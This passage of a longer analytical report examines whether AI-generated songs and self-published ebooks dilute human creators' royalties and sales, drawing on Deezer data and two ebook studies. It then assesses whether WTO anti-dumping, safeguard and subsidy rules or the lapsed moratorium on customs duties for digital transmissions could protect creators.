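Bob Sturm, who researches AI and music at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, doubts that detection can keep up. He told Knauth that each generator leaves its own traces, which change with every new version, so services have to keep retraining their detectors. *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (Chelosky, 2026) reports that Spotify combines detection with upload patterns and listener feedback, and expects detection to get harder. Deezer says it has made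 its tool better at recognising generators it was not trained on.

Deezer's 99.8 percent figure covers only the recognition of AI songs. The 85 percent figure depends on a separate judgement about which plays came from bots. In 2025 Deezer still put the fraudulent share of AI plays at up to 70 percent, which would leave human tracks with €99.08 in the example. The rise to 85 percent could mean that fraud grew or that Deezer got better at finding it. Deezer gives both shares as "up to", so the true share may be lower.

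The detector also does not usually flag songs made partly with AI. If a producer generates a backing track and sings over it, the song counts as human-made in Deezer's figures.

### Do AI songs replace human songs or add to listening?

If the royalty pool is fixed, human artists as a group lose the same amount for a given AI share of plays, whether AI plays replace human plays or add to them. Suppose a €100 pool is split equally among 10,000 plays, all of human songs. If listeners replace 300 of those plays with AI songs, each play still earns one cent, and human tracks receive €97. If listeners instead keep all 10,000 human plays and add 309 AI plays, each play earns 0.97 cents, and human tracks again receive €97.

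However, who loses depends on whether AI songs replace human ones or only add plays. If they replace human songs, the artists whose listeners switch lose the most. These are perhaps the makers of background music for studying or sleeping, whose listeners may not care who made a track. If AI songs only add plays, every artist loses the same 3 percent, including those whose fans would never listen to AI music. Fraudulent plays always have this second effect, because no listener has given up a human song for them.

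The loss could disappear if AI songs made the pool bigger. To offset an AI share of 3 percent, AI would have to increase the pool by about 3.1 percent, through new subscribers or higher prices. Bots with fake free accounts bring in no subscription money. Advertising may work differently, because where a platform pays a song from the adverts shown next to it, extra listening brings in extra money, so an AI song need not take anything from the others. YouTube's rules are consistent with this, since fully AI songs there still earn advertising revenue.

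No published figures show whether AI songs replace listening to other music or add to it. Luminate's survey found that interest in AI music had fallen over six months, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and listening had not risen in line with uploads. That suggests few people are deliberately switching, but people also hear AI songs without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI song in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The groups were different, and one song in a playlist may mean very few plays, so the gap shows only that many listeners are unaware of what they have saved.

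AI songs' share of plays on Deezer, 1 to 3 percent, is also low partly because the service keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer credits this policy for the low share. It has not reported how many plays AI songs get when a service recommends them like any others. In an earlier Ipsos survey, 97 percent of people could not tell two AI songs from one human song in a blind test. If listeners cannot hear a difference, recommendations could shift many plays between human and AI music.

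Tidal plans to remove AI music from its service in mid-December 2026, which may provide a better test of whether AI songs replace human ones. If they do, plays of human songs should rise after the removal by about as much as AI plays fall. If AI songs only add to listening, total plays should drop instead. Tidal would have to publish its play counts for anyone else to check this, and any change in its number of subscribers would make the result harder to interpret.

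### The forecast for 2028

Deezer's press releases cite a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, a worldwide confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. The forecast puts almost a quarter of what music creators earn "at risk" by 2028, a sum of up to €4 billion. Deezer, which took part in the study, quotes the result without the assumptions behind it, but the formula gives an idea of what would have to happen for the forecast to come true.

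If the whole loss came through royalty pools, AI songs would have to take a quarter of all paid plays, which is at least eight times their present share on Deezer. If services also removed 85 percent of AI plays as fraudulent, AI songs would need about 69 percent of all plays before human tracks lost a quarter of the pool. For streaming alone to cause a loss of that size, a great many real people would have to choose AI music, or at least not skip it. Services would also have to divide royalties by plays and keep paying for AI songs, and AI would have to bring in little new revenue to share.

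Songwriters also earn money outside streaming, for example when a film, an advert or a shop uses their music. If a film-maker generates a soundtrack instead of paying for one, the songwriter loses the whole fee, whereas streaming losses are spread across a royalty pool. Part of the forecast could therefore come true without any change in Deezer's figures. "At risk" is also a looser phrase than "lost", and CISAC's members have an interest in a high number.

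Recent trends do not point to a loss of a quarter so soon. Deezer put AI music at 1 to 3 percent of plays in January, April and July 2026, while daily AI uploads rose by half. The consultancy OC&C reached a similar view in February 2026, according to Advanced Television's *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood* (2026). OC&C found that AI makes music easier to produce but no easier to get heard, because what people discover still depends on streaming services and labels' marketing power.

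Total income has not fallen either. IFPI, the record industry's trade body, reported that worldwide recorded music revenue rose 6.4 percent in 2025 to $31.7 billion, its eleventh straight year of growth, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music*. Royalties can be diluted even when the total rises. If a royalty pool grew by 6.4 percent and AI songs took 3 percent of it, human tracks would still earn 3.2 percent more than the year before, though less than they would have earned without AI. An artist who looked only at annual royalties would not notice the loss, and a court would have to estimate it from the services' play counts.

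## Do AI-written books reduce what human authors earn?

Authors who self-publish ebooks can lose money to AI in the same ways as photographers and musicians. Readers may buy an AI-written novel instead of theirs, or borrow one through a subscription. Most self-published ebooks in the United States come out through Kindle Direct Publishing, an Amazon service that lists books at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Many are also in Kindle Unlimited, which lets readers borrow books for a monthly fee.

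*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed sales evidence. It covers 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The novels were drawn at random, keeping the mix of genres, from the self-published titles of those years that reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking at least once. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales, prices and ranks up to 29 June 2026.

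### How the books were sorted

The researchers obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram splits a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages with any label other than "Human Written". Books that score zero count as having "no AI text", those up to 25 percent "light" AI text, and those above 25 percent "substantial" AI text. The table gives each group's share of titles, sales and revenue, counting pre-orders and roughly the first three months after release.

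| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. The 25 percent threshold for "substantial" is arbitrary, but moving it does not change the pattern. At 50 percent, AI books made up 15 percent of titles and earned 7.1 percent of revenue.

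Pangram's tests found a false alarm rate of 0.04 percent. If that rate holds for each passage, a human-written novel of 200 passages has about an 8 percent chance of at least one false alarm, which would move it into the light group. It would need more than 50 false alarms to reach the substantial group. Missed AI text is a bigger worry. If uploaders learn to disguise AI text, more AI books will end up in the "no AI text" group and lower its average earnings, since AI books tend to earn less.

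Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent of sales in spring 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, before Amazon's commission. Among the 50 top-earning books of each kind, phrases found in only a handful of earlier books covered 45 percent of the words in books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in books with no AI text. This measure does not show that anyone copied a particular book.

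### Did earnings per book fall?

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles in the sample with sales in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold and copies sold grew 7.3-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by about 54 percent. The average price per copy rose by about 22 percent, so the fall came from titles selling fewer copies on average.

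But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, and that alone produces much of this fall. Suppose authors release ten books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. In the first quarter, ten books earn $1,000, or $100 each. In the thirteenth, 130 books earn $3,400, or about $26 each. The number of books has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, so revenue per book has fallen by almost three quarters, even though each new book earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

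Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem in a second comparison that counts only revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release. Revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI books pulling down the average cannot be the only cause. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where books with no AI text earned 35 percent more. AI reached that genre latest and least, so they think a market-wide slump is unlikely to explain the fall elsewhere.

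This is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Fantasy may have boomed for reasons unrelated to AI, and it is only one genre. Revenue per book also rose in every group in 2024, when AI books were already spreading. The 2023 and 2025 books also have different authors. A wave of beginners writing without AI would lower the average for books with no AI text, even if every established author earned as much as before. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational.

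Their evidence on rankings has a similar weakness. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places among the sampled books in months and genres with few AI books, and about 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some fall would occur even if Amazon assigned the places at random, because AI books would make up a larger share of the books competing for them.

### How large could the loss be?

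If every sale of a book with substantial AI text replaced a sale of another book in the sample, the other books lost about 20 percent of their potential sales in spring 2026. This is a rough upper limit. The loss is smaller if some readers bought AI books in addition to what they would have bought anyway. It could be larger if AI books made the store so tiresome to search that people bought less, or if the detector missed many of them. Adding the books with light AI text would raise the limit to about 40 percent, but many of those may be human novels with a few AI-written or wrongly flagged passages.

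Most of the new competition in the sample came from books with no AI text. They make up about 9,070 of the 14,419 titles, an average of nearly 700 a quarter. The sample contains about 376 titles in total for the first quarter of 2023, so the supply of apparently human-written novels grew too. A growing market with many new sellers would have lowered revenue per title even without AI.

### Why Kindle Unlimited matters

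Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited. The gap in revenue share was 8.4 points smaller in those genres.

A plausible reason is that subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. Someone who would not spend $5 on a novel by a stranger may borrow it and keep reading. Amazon pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages subscribers read, so an AI book can reduce other authors' payments much as an AI song does in a royalty pool.

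The sales data are not a direct test of this, because they do not separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate revenue by multiplying copies by the consumer price, so they may value a borrowed book at its full price, which is not what its author receives. They compare only the genres with the highest and lowest Kindle Unlimited availability, and do not claim that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference. A smaller lead over AI books does not mean that human authors earned less in those genres, since the AI books may have found their own readers.

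### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the whole Amazon ebook market, including nonfiction and books from traditional publishers. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated readership for a random sample of 331,360 books by projecting how many customer ratings each would have six years after release. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

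The share of new books with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022. It rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. These figures are higher than those for genre novels, partly because AI is more common in categories such as travel and computing and because Reimers and Waldfogel include books that hardly sell. AI books received about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of this gap is because less successful authors are more likely to use AI, but authors' AI books also attracted fewer readers than their own other books.

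Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus by 0.44 percent in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025. They had suggested in January that the long-run gain could be a quarter to a half. In a later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest.

These estimates come from comparing the value of all new books with the value of the human-written ones alone. The result depends on σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily readers swap one book for another. If S is the combined appeal of all books, surplus in a small market is roughly proportional to S^(1 − σ), and the readership of human-written books is roughly proportional to S^(−σ).

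Reimers and Waldfogel don't report the effect on human authors, but it can be estimated from the same formulas. With their σ of 0.443, a 7.23 percent rise in surplus means that AI books increased S by about 13 percent. The readership of human-written books in 2025 is then multiplied by 1.13^(−0.443), or about 0.95, a loss of about 5 percent. The loss is about 3 percent with a σ of 0.25 and about 9 percent with 0.75. These figures show only what the model implies, because they depend on σ, which comes from Reimers and Waldfogel's earlier research on ratings and reviews. They also measure readership rather than income.

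In a separate set of 479,650 books in eight narrow categories, the output of authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022, before the AI boom, was stable until mid-2023 and then rose. The later version of the paper adds that these authors kept up their output of books written without AI. By contrast, human creators published less on the stock-image marketplace and on Pixiv. Writers may be less exposed to competition from AI than those creators, or they may be writing more to make up for lower earnings per book.

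One of the two studies of books found that the average human-written book's readership stayed about constant, while the other found that its revenue fell. Both findings could be true if prices dropped, or if genre fiction differs from the rest of the market. The readership finding rests partly on projection, because books released in late 2025 had only a few months of ratings. That study also probably counts some AI books as human, because a 1,000-word preview can miss AI text in later chapters. Both studies found that AI books are spreading, but these findings are not fully independent because both used the AI detector Pangram.

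### Amazon's limits and disclosure rules

Since 2023, Amazon has three times reduced the number of new books an author may upload. Publishers Weekly reported that in September 2023 Amazon set a limit of three titles a day "in order to help protect against abuse", although the company said it had not seen a spike in publishing. In 2025 the limit became ten a week. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that since 21 September 2026 it has been two a week in each format, such as ebook or paperback. Amazon's only stated reason was wanting "a positive publishing experience for all authors", but Holloway attributes the limits to AI-generated titles.

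A limit of two ebooks a week still allows 104 a year. The most prolific AI users in the study of genre novels published dozens of books a year, so the limit would not affect many of them. It would restrict someone like the romance writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names. It would not stop thousands of newcomers from uploading one book each. Holloway reports that Kobo, a rival ebook store, has gone further and rejected 45 percent of the titles people tried to upload.

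Authors must also tell Amazon when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, a rule that dates from September 2023, as Publishers Weekly reported at the time. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, text that an AI tool created counts as AI-generated even if the author then edited it heavily. Authors need not report using AI only to suggest ideas or to correct or improve text they wrote themselves. Pangram may flag some of that AI-polished text, so its count could differ from Amazon's even if every author were honest.

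Amazon does not pass this information on to readers, and none of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether it contained AI text, so readers who would rather buy from a human author have no reliable way to do so. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the lack of disclosure helps AI books compete, but they have no data to test this. An Amazon spokesperson told Rogelberg (*‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, 2026) that the company removes books that break its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not".

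### Separating dilution from ordinary entry

New human-written books take sales from existing authors, as AI books do. Suppose readers of a genre spend $1,000 on 100 human-written books, or $10 each. Then 20 new human-written books and 30 AI books arrive, each AI book earns half as much as a human-written one, and total spending stays the same. Human-written books now earn about $7.41 each. Without the AI books they would have earned $8.33, so $1.67 of the fall comes from the new human-written books and about 93 cents from the AI books.

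Making this split with real data requires estimating how many books would have appeared without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 311 of 824 authors published more after their first book with substantial AI text. Among the 385 who went on to release more such books, 287 did, but a group chosen for continuing to publish is bound to look productive. Some authors had no earlier book in the sample, so any later one counted as an increase.

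Dating AI use by an author's first flagged work is also a problem because prolific authors have more chances to be flagged. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) criticises a study of scientists that used this method. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, output seemed to rise in much the same way, and it also rose when they used only data from before ChatGPT. Reimers and Waldfogel have better evidence that AI added books, since the growth in releases over the 2022 level closely matches the share of releases in which they detected AI.

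A convincing test would follow the earnings of the same authors from before 2023 and compare genres that AI entered heavily with genres it barely touched. Kim and colleagues did something similar with the franchises on Pixiv. For books, researchers would also have to count new human-written and AI titles separately, to see whether an extra AI title reduces existing authors' earnings more or less than an extra human-written one. They would need to account for uploaders choosing genres that are already growing, because that growth could hide a loss. US judges have asked for this kind of evidence in copyright cases over AI training, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors sued over the use of their books.

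The September 2026 upload limit may offer one such test. It should cut new releases most in genres with many high-volume uploaders, so if AI books were diluting earnings, the earnings of established authors in those genres should recover more than those of authors elsewhere. The effect may be too small to detect if most AI books come from occasional uploaders. Amazon is best placed to check, because it knows what authors declared about AI, how many pages subscribers read and how much it paid each author.

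## Is it dumping in the sense of trade law?

Creators who can show that AI works cut their earnings still need a law that treats the loss as harm. Trade remedies look promising because they count domestic producers' losses directly. In trade law, though, dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually its home price, whereas in everyday speech it means unloading a huge quantity of something cheap on a market. A company can therefore export millions of cheap pictures without dumping any of them.

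The anti-dumping rules come from Article VI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, and from the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers both. The rules do not regulate firms that dump, only how governments may react (WTO, 1996). A photographer therefore cannot use them to sue an AI firm. The photographer's industry has to ask its own government to investigate and charge a duty on the imports.

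### What an authority must show

An authority may charge an anti-dumping duty only after showing that the export price is below the normal value of a like product and that this dumping has caused material injury to the domestic industry. In the EU, the European Commission must also check that a duty would not go against the European interest.

The UK's Trade Remedies Authority explains in *Determining dumping and anti-dumping duties* (2025) that the dumping margin is a percentage of the export price:

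margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

If a company sells a poster for €10 at home and €8 abroad, the dumping margin is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. A 25 percent duty on €8 adds €2 and brings the price to €10. The authority adjusts both prices for differences in taxes, quantities, terms of sale and the like before comparing them. In the UK, a margin below 2 percent ends the case against that exporter.

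If the exporter sells nothing at home, or too little for a meaningful comparison (normally less than 5 percent of its sales to the importing country), the authority can use the price in a suitable third country instead of the home price. It can also construct a normal value by adding a reasonable amount for administration, selling and profit to the cost of production.

Article 2.2.1 of the agreement also lets an authority disregard home sales below cost if they meet three conditions. The exporter must have made them over an extended period, normally a year and never less than six months. They must be substantial in quantity, meaning that the average price was below the average cost or that at least 20 percent of the volume was sold below cost. Their prices must also be too low to recover all costs within a reasonable time. Cost means the full cost per unit, including fixed costs and overheads,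 so the test is harder on the seller than the usual antitrust test for predatory pricing.

### Does an AI picture have a dumping margin?

The table shows the margin for four sellers.

| What the seller does | Normal value | Export price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges more at home than abroad | €10 | €8 | 25% |
| Charges one price everywhere and covers its costs | €10 | €10 | 0% |
| Charges one price everywhere and loses money | €13 (constructed) | €10 | 30% |
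| Charges less in poorer countries | €10 | €5 | 100% |

Image libraries and music services sell subscriptions, and an individual AI song has no price of its own on a service that pays from a royalty pool. If the subscription price is the same everywhere and covers the seller's costs, there is no dumping margin, however many AI works the catalogue contains. A service that charges less in poorer countries could have a margin there, but it would apply to the whole subscription. A duty would raise the price of human-made works along with AI ones, including works by the creators who had asked for protection.

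The third row is the most promising for creators, because some AI firms may sell at a loss both at home and abroad. Suppose an image generator subscription costs the firm €12 to provide, including overheads, and a reasonable profit is €1. An authority that disregarded the loss-making home sales could construct a normal value of €13. If the export price were €10, it could then find a dumping margin of 30 percent.

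The firm would dispute how authorities calculate its costs. Training a model is expensive, but the firm pays for it once and can then serve many customers. The WTO agreement requires authorities to adjust for one-off spending that benefits later production. When a start-up phase affects costs, they must use the costs at the end of that phase, or the most recent costs available if the phase outlasts the investigation. A young AI firm could use this rule to argue for a lower cost than its early accounts show.

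Free accounts could also create a dumping margin even when a firm charges the same prices at home and abroad. Suppose half of its users in each market pay €20, half pay nothing, and each user costs the firm €8. If the authority disregards the free accounts at home as sales below cost, the normal value is €20. If it also keeps the free accounts abroad in the average export price, that price is €10 and the dumping margin is 100 percent. The firm could reply that a free account is not a sale, or that a fair comparison must allow for the difference in terms.

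These calculations concern the generator, whose rivals are other AI firms. Photographers compete with the pictures, which can sell above cost. Suppose an uploader pays $10 for a month's use of a generator, makes 1,000 pictures, and sells 250 of them once each. The generator costs 4 cents per sale. If the uploader also spends ten hours on the work and values each hour at $15, the cost rises to 64 cents. On the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, an artist earned about $1 when a subscriber with a typical plan used a picture, so the uploader would be selling above cost. A photographer who spent $50 on each picture could not compete, but the agreement compares the exporter's price with the exporter's own costs, not its rivals'.

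### Are AI pictures and photographs like products?

A like product is one identical to the import or, failing that, one that closely resembles it. The UK authority looks at physical features, sales channels, end uses and production methods, among other things. An AI picture and a photograph may reach the same buyer through the same library at the same price, and the evidence from the marketplace suggests buyers often take one instead of the other. Their production methods differ, but that is only one criterion, so an authority could reasonably find that they are like products.

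That finding would both help and hurt photographers. The domestic industry consists of the producers of the like product, so it would include domestic uploaders of AI pictures, whose gains could cancel out the photographers' losses. If total sales rose while sales of human-made pictures fell, as happened on the marketplace, an authority might find no injury. If it decided instead that the two kinds of picture were not alike, photographers would have no standing to complain about AI pictures. Their best hope would be a product definition that covered both kinds but excluded domestic uploaders of AI pictures. The agreement allows an authority to leave out producers who import the dumped product, but uploaders who generate pictures domestically might not count as importers.

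Photographers would also have to organise. Under Article 5.4, the producers who support a complaint must account for at least 25 percent of domestic output, and for more than half of the output of all producers who take a position for or against it. A steel industry with five firms can meet these thresholds easily, but thousands of photographers, many of them part-time, would struggle even to measure their output.

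Anti-dumping duties apply only to imports, but many uploaders live in the same country as the creators whose sales they take. If a German photographer loses sales to a German uploader, the competing pictures are German, even if the generator runs on a US server and an American library sells the licence.

### Injury and its cause

Creators would have a better case on injury than they do under antitrust law. The factors listed in the WTO agreement include falls in sales, profits, output and market share, and effects on wages and employment. Falling sales of human-made pictures would count even if buyers preferred the AI ones. An authority must also consider whether the imports undercut domestic prices or held them down. Pictures in the same library do not undercut each other under uniform pricing, but no single factor decides the outcome.

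An industry can also complain of a threat of injury, but the threat must be clearly foreseen and imminent, and the evidence must be facts and not conjecture. The CISAC forecast of what music creators could lose by 2028 would be weak evidence, at least without the assumptions behind it.

Causation is harder to prove. Article 3.5 requires authorities to separate the effects of dumping from harm with other causes, such as changes in consumption patterns, competition between foreign and domestic producers, and "developments in technology". Most of the harm from content flooding seems to fall into these categories. As in *Brunswick*, the authority would have to ask what would have happened without the wrong. If a foreign AI picture sold for €8 instead of €10, it would have to estimate how many sales the photographer would have kept had the price been €10. Buyers who chose the AI picture for its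 subject, or because they could have one made in seconds, would have chosen it at €10 too.

The agreement does not exempt new technology. A foreign firm that cut its export prices below its home prices could still face a duty if the cut caused material injury. But an industry could not use the duty to recover losses caused by machines making pictures cheaply.

### Goods, services and files

GATT covers only goods. A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services and contains no anti-dumping rules. An AI-written paperback or a printed AI picture is a good. In a dispute over Canada's treatment of American magazines, the WTO held that magazines are goods too, even though they carry advertising services. Whether downloads and streams are goods or services is much less clear.

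WTO members have not settled whether digital content sent electronically is a good or a service, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), written for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. India and South Africa have argued that films, printed matter, video games, software and music are digitised goods when people download them. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include the supply of services. Indonesia created a tariff heading in 2018 for software and other digital goods sent electronically, but kept the duty at zero. It has since promised the United States that it will abolish its tariff lines for intangible products.

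*United States v. Eurodif* (2009) shows how much depends on a physical object. American power companies gave foreign enrichment firms natural uranium and paid them to supply enriched uranium, the fuel for nuclear reactors. The firms argued that they sold an enrichment service, so anti-dumping duties could not apply. The US Commerce Department treated the deals as sales of goods, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld its decision. The firms supplied equivalent material from their stocks instead of returning each customer's own uranium. The Court compared this with giving a chip maker sand and cash, which is buying chips, whereas someone who takes dirty shirts to a laundry is buying cleaning. If the contract's label settled the matter, importers of sweaters could avoid duties by signing one contract for wool and another for knitting.

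A user who types a few words into an image generator is arguably closer to the chip buyer than to the laundry customer, because the user supplies very little and receives a finished picture. *Eurodif* could help a creator answer the claim that the generator merely performs a service. But the enriched uranium in that case physically crossed the border, unlike a picture file.

In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that digital files sent electronically into the country are not "articles" under the law against unfair imports. ClearCorrect made plastic aligners that straighten teeth. Staff in Pakistan designed digital models of each patient's teeth and sent the files to Texas, where the company 3D-printed the models and shaped the aligners around them. A competitor, Align Technology, complained of patent infringement to the US International Trade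 Commission (ITC), which can act against the unfair importation of "articles". The ITC decided that the files were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them. The court overturned the order by two votes to one, holding that "articles" means material things, partly because the law provides for customs officers to exclude and seize them at the border. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover every kind of unfair import, including new ones, and that other US agencies already treated software sent over the internet as an import.

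*ClearCorrect* is not an anti-dumping case, and the anti-dumping statute uses the word "merchandise" rather than "articles". The majority's reasoning would still be hard to avoid, since "merchandise" suggests a material thing at least as strongly as "articles" does. The Commerce Department would also find a wider reading harder to defend than it did in *Eurodif*. The Supreme Court deferred to the department's reasonable reading there, but ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024.

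Another country could take Newman's view and treat downloads as goods. If it charged an anti-dumping duty on them, the exporter's government could challenge the duty at the WTO. According to a course pack from the Jean Monnet Program, WTO panels defer somewhat to national authorities in such cases, on both the facts and the interpretation of the law. That might help the importing country defend its findings, but the country would still have to persuade the panel that the files were products.

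### The end of the WTO's ban on digital customs duties

Until 2026, a country that wanted to tax AI works at the border also faced a WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members agreed to it in 1998 and regularly renewed it at their ministerial conferences. It was a political promise, which other members could not enforce through WTO dispute settlement. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports that the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended in March without a renewal. The moratorium then expired. The United States had wanted an extension to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye had wanted two years, according to Jose.

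It has not returned. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members made no decision on it at their October 2026 meeting. Türkiye had said in May that it would not block a temporary extension.

Since 8 May 2026, a coalition that had 23 members that month has also promised not to charge such duties among its members. Another 67 WTO members are bringing into force an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans them. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that opponents have blocked its adoption as an official WTO agreement. *Brazil Enacts Mercosur E-commerce Agreement Into Law* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that in August Brazil enacted a ban on customs duties on digital trade within Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The United States has also obtained permanent promises from several countries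 in bilateral tariff deals. Many of these commitments cover the content of a transmission as well as the signal that carries it, so they would exempt an imported AI song or picture from these duties.

A country outside such arrangements can now charge an ordinary customs duty on digital imports without breaking the moratorium or having to prove dumping. It would still have to respect its other WTO commitments, which depend on whether the imports are goods or services. A duty on imported services, for example, could breach a commitment to treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike.

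The duty would also be hard to collect. Jose points out that customs officers would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it enters the country and where it comes from. An AI picture may combine a German user's instructions, an American model and a server in Ireland. Unless the officers could tell AI works from human ones, foreign photographers and musicians would have to pay the duty too, while domestic uploaders would pay nothing.

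### A dumping rule for shipping services

The EU has shown that a dumping rule can cover a service. Council Regulation 4057/86, adopted in December 1986, allows a "redressive duty" on foreign shipping lines that charge unfairly low freight rates. Because a sea route has no home market to supply a normal price, the regulation uses as its benchmark the rate that established lines without state advantages charge for a similar service on the same or a comparable route. If there is no such rate, the authority constructs one from the costs of comparable lines plus a reasonable profit.

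The line must have charged the low rates for at least six months, and must have been able to do so because a non-EU state gave it "non-commercial advantages". The rates must also seriously disturb the pattern of freight on the route and cause or threaten major injury to European shipowners.

In January 1989 the Council applied the regulation to Hyundai Merchant Marine, a South Korean line that carried containers between Europe and Australia. It found that advantages from the South Korean state let Hyundai charge less than the normal rate, and that European lines on the route suffered major injury. It set a duty of 450 ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro, on each twenty-foot container. A 2004 EU regulation applied a similar idea to airlines, but nobody used it and the EU replaced it in 2019.

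A rule like this for AI content would avoid two of the problems with ordinary anti-dumping law, because it would require neither a good nor a home-market price. It would still miss most content flooding. In a library with uniform pricing, AI pictures cost the same as photographs, so they would not be priced below the normal rate. Most uploaders get no help from a foreign government. A flood of AI works also comes from many uploaders, unlike the Hyundai case, which involved a single company whose containers officials could count.

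### Safeguards and subsidy rules

Safeguards temporarily restrict a surge of imports, whether or not the prices are unfair. They require a higher level of injury than anti-dumping duties do, because the domestic industry must suffer or face "serious" injury. But that industry can include producers of directly competitive goods as well as like ones, so photographers could qualify even if an authority found AI pictures too different from photographs to be like products.

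The law professor Tsai-fang Chen (2025) explains in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* why safeguards would still be of little use against AI. They apply to goods, one product at a time, while AI affects many industries at once. The government must also show that the surge in imports resulted from unforeseen developments. It cannot single out the main exporting country, and the countries whose exports it restricts can ask for compensation. There is no safeguard for services, because Article X of GATS called for negotiations on one but members have never agreed on it.

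Countervailing duties offset a foreign government's subsidy. The WTO's subsidy agreement applies only to trade in goods, and although GATS calls for negotiations on subsidies for services, members have not agreed on any rules. As Chen notes, foreign competitors therefore have no clear legal remedy when a government subsidizes AI firms that sell services. Private money does not count as a subsidy under the agreement. If investors cover an AI firm's losses so that it can offer a cheap generator, photographers cannot ask for a countervailing duty, even on printed pictures, which are goods. A copyright exception for AI training would also be hard to describe as a subsidy, because the government gives the firm neither money nor goods.

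The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, closes part of this gap. It covers companies that sell goods or services in the EU with financial support from a non-EU government. The European Commission can investigate on its own initiative and can order a company to repay a subsidy, reduce its presence in a market or share infrastructure that the subsidy paid for. The regulation could cover a state-funded AI firm that offered its generator to Europeans at a very low price.

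The regulation protects competition in the EU market, so an illustrator's lost income is relevant only as evidence that the subsidy has distorted competition. The Commission may weigh the distortion against the subsidy's benefits. Creators can send it information but cannot oblige it to open a case. The company under investigation must have received the subsidy or benefited from it, so the regulation would be hard to apply to an ordinary uploader who pays for a subsidised generator.

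### Chen's proposal for an AI safeguard

Chen argues that WTO members should create a special safeguard for AI. It would cover goods, services and combinations of the two, and a government could use it for several sectors at once. The government would not have to show unforeseen developments. Actual or potential job loss would be enough to prove injury, even if the industry's output and profits held up. Developing countries would not owe compensation to the exporters.

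Chen also wants members to be free to treat AI that replaces workers differently from AI that assists them. The doctrine of technological neutrality may limit that freedom. In a dispute over US restrictions on online gambling, a WTO panel held that a country opening a service sector to cross-border supply normally opens it to every means of delivery. A country that promised decades ago to admit foreign translators may therefore have to admit foreign translation software. If it favoured human translators, it might have to show that human and machine translation are not "like" services, although customers may see little difference.

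Chen's case for the proposal rests partly on the expectation that governments will protect workers from AI whatever WTO law allows. Chen would rather they do so under rules on transparency, time limits and proof of job losses than outside the WTO. When Chen wrote in November 2025, the moratorium still ruled out customs duties on AI services. It has since expired, which removes one of the obstacles the essay describes but does not create any of those rules.

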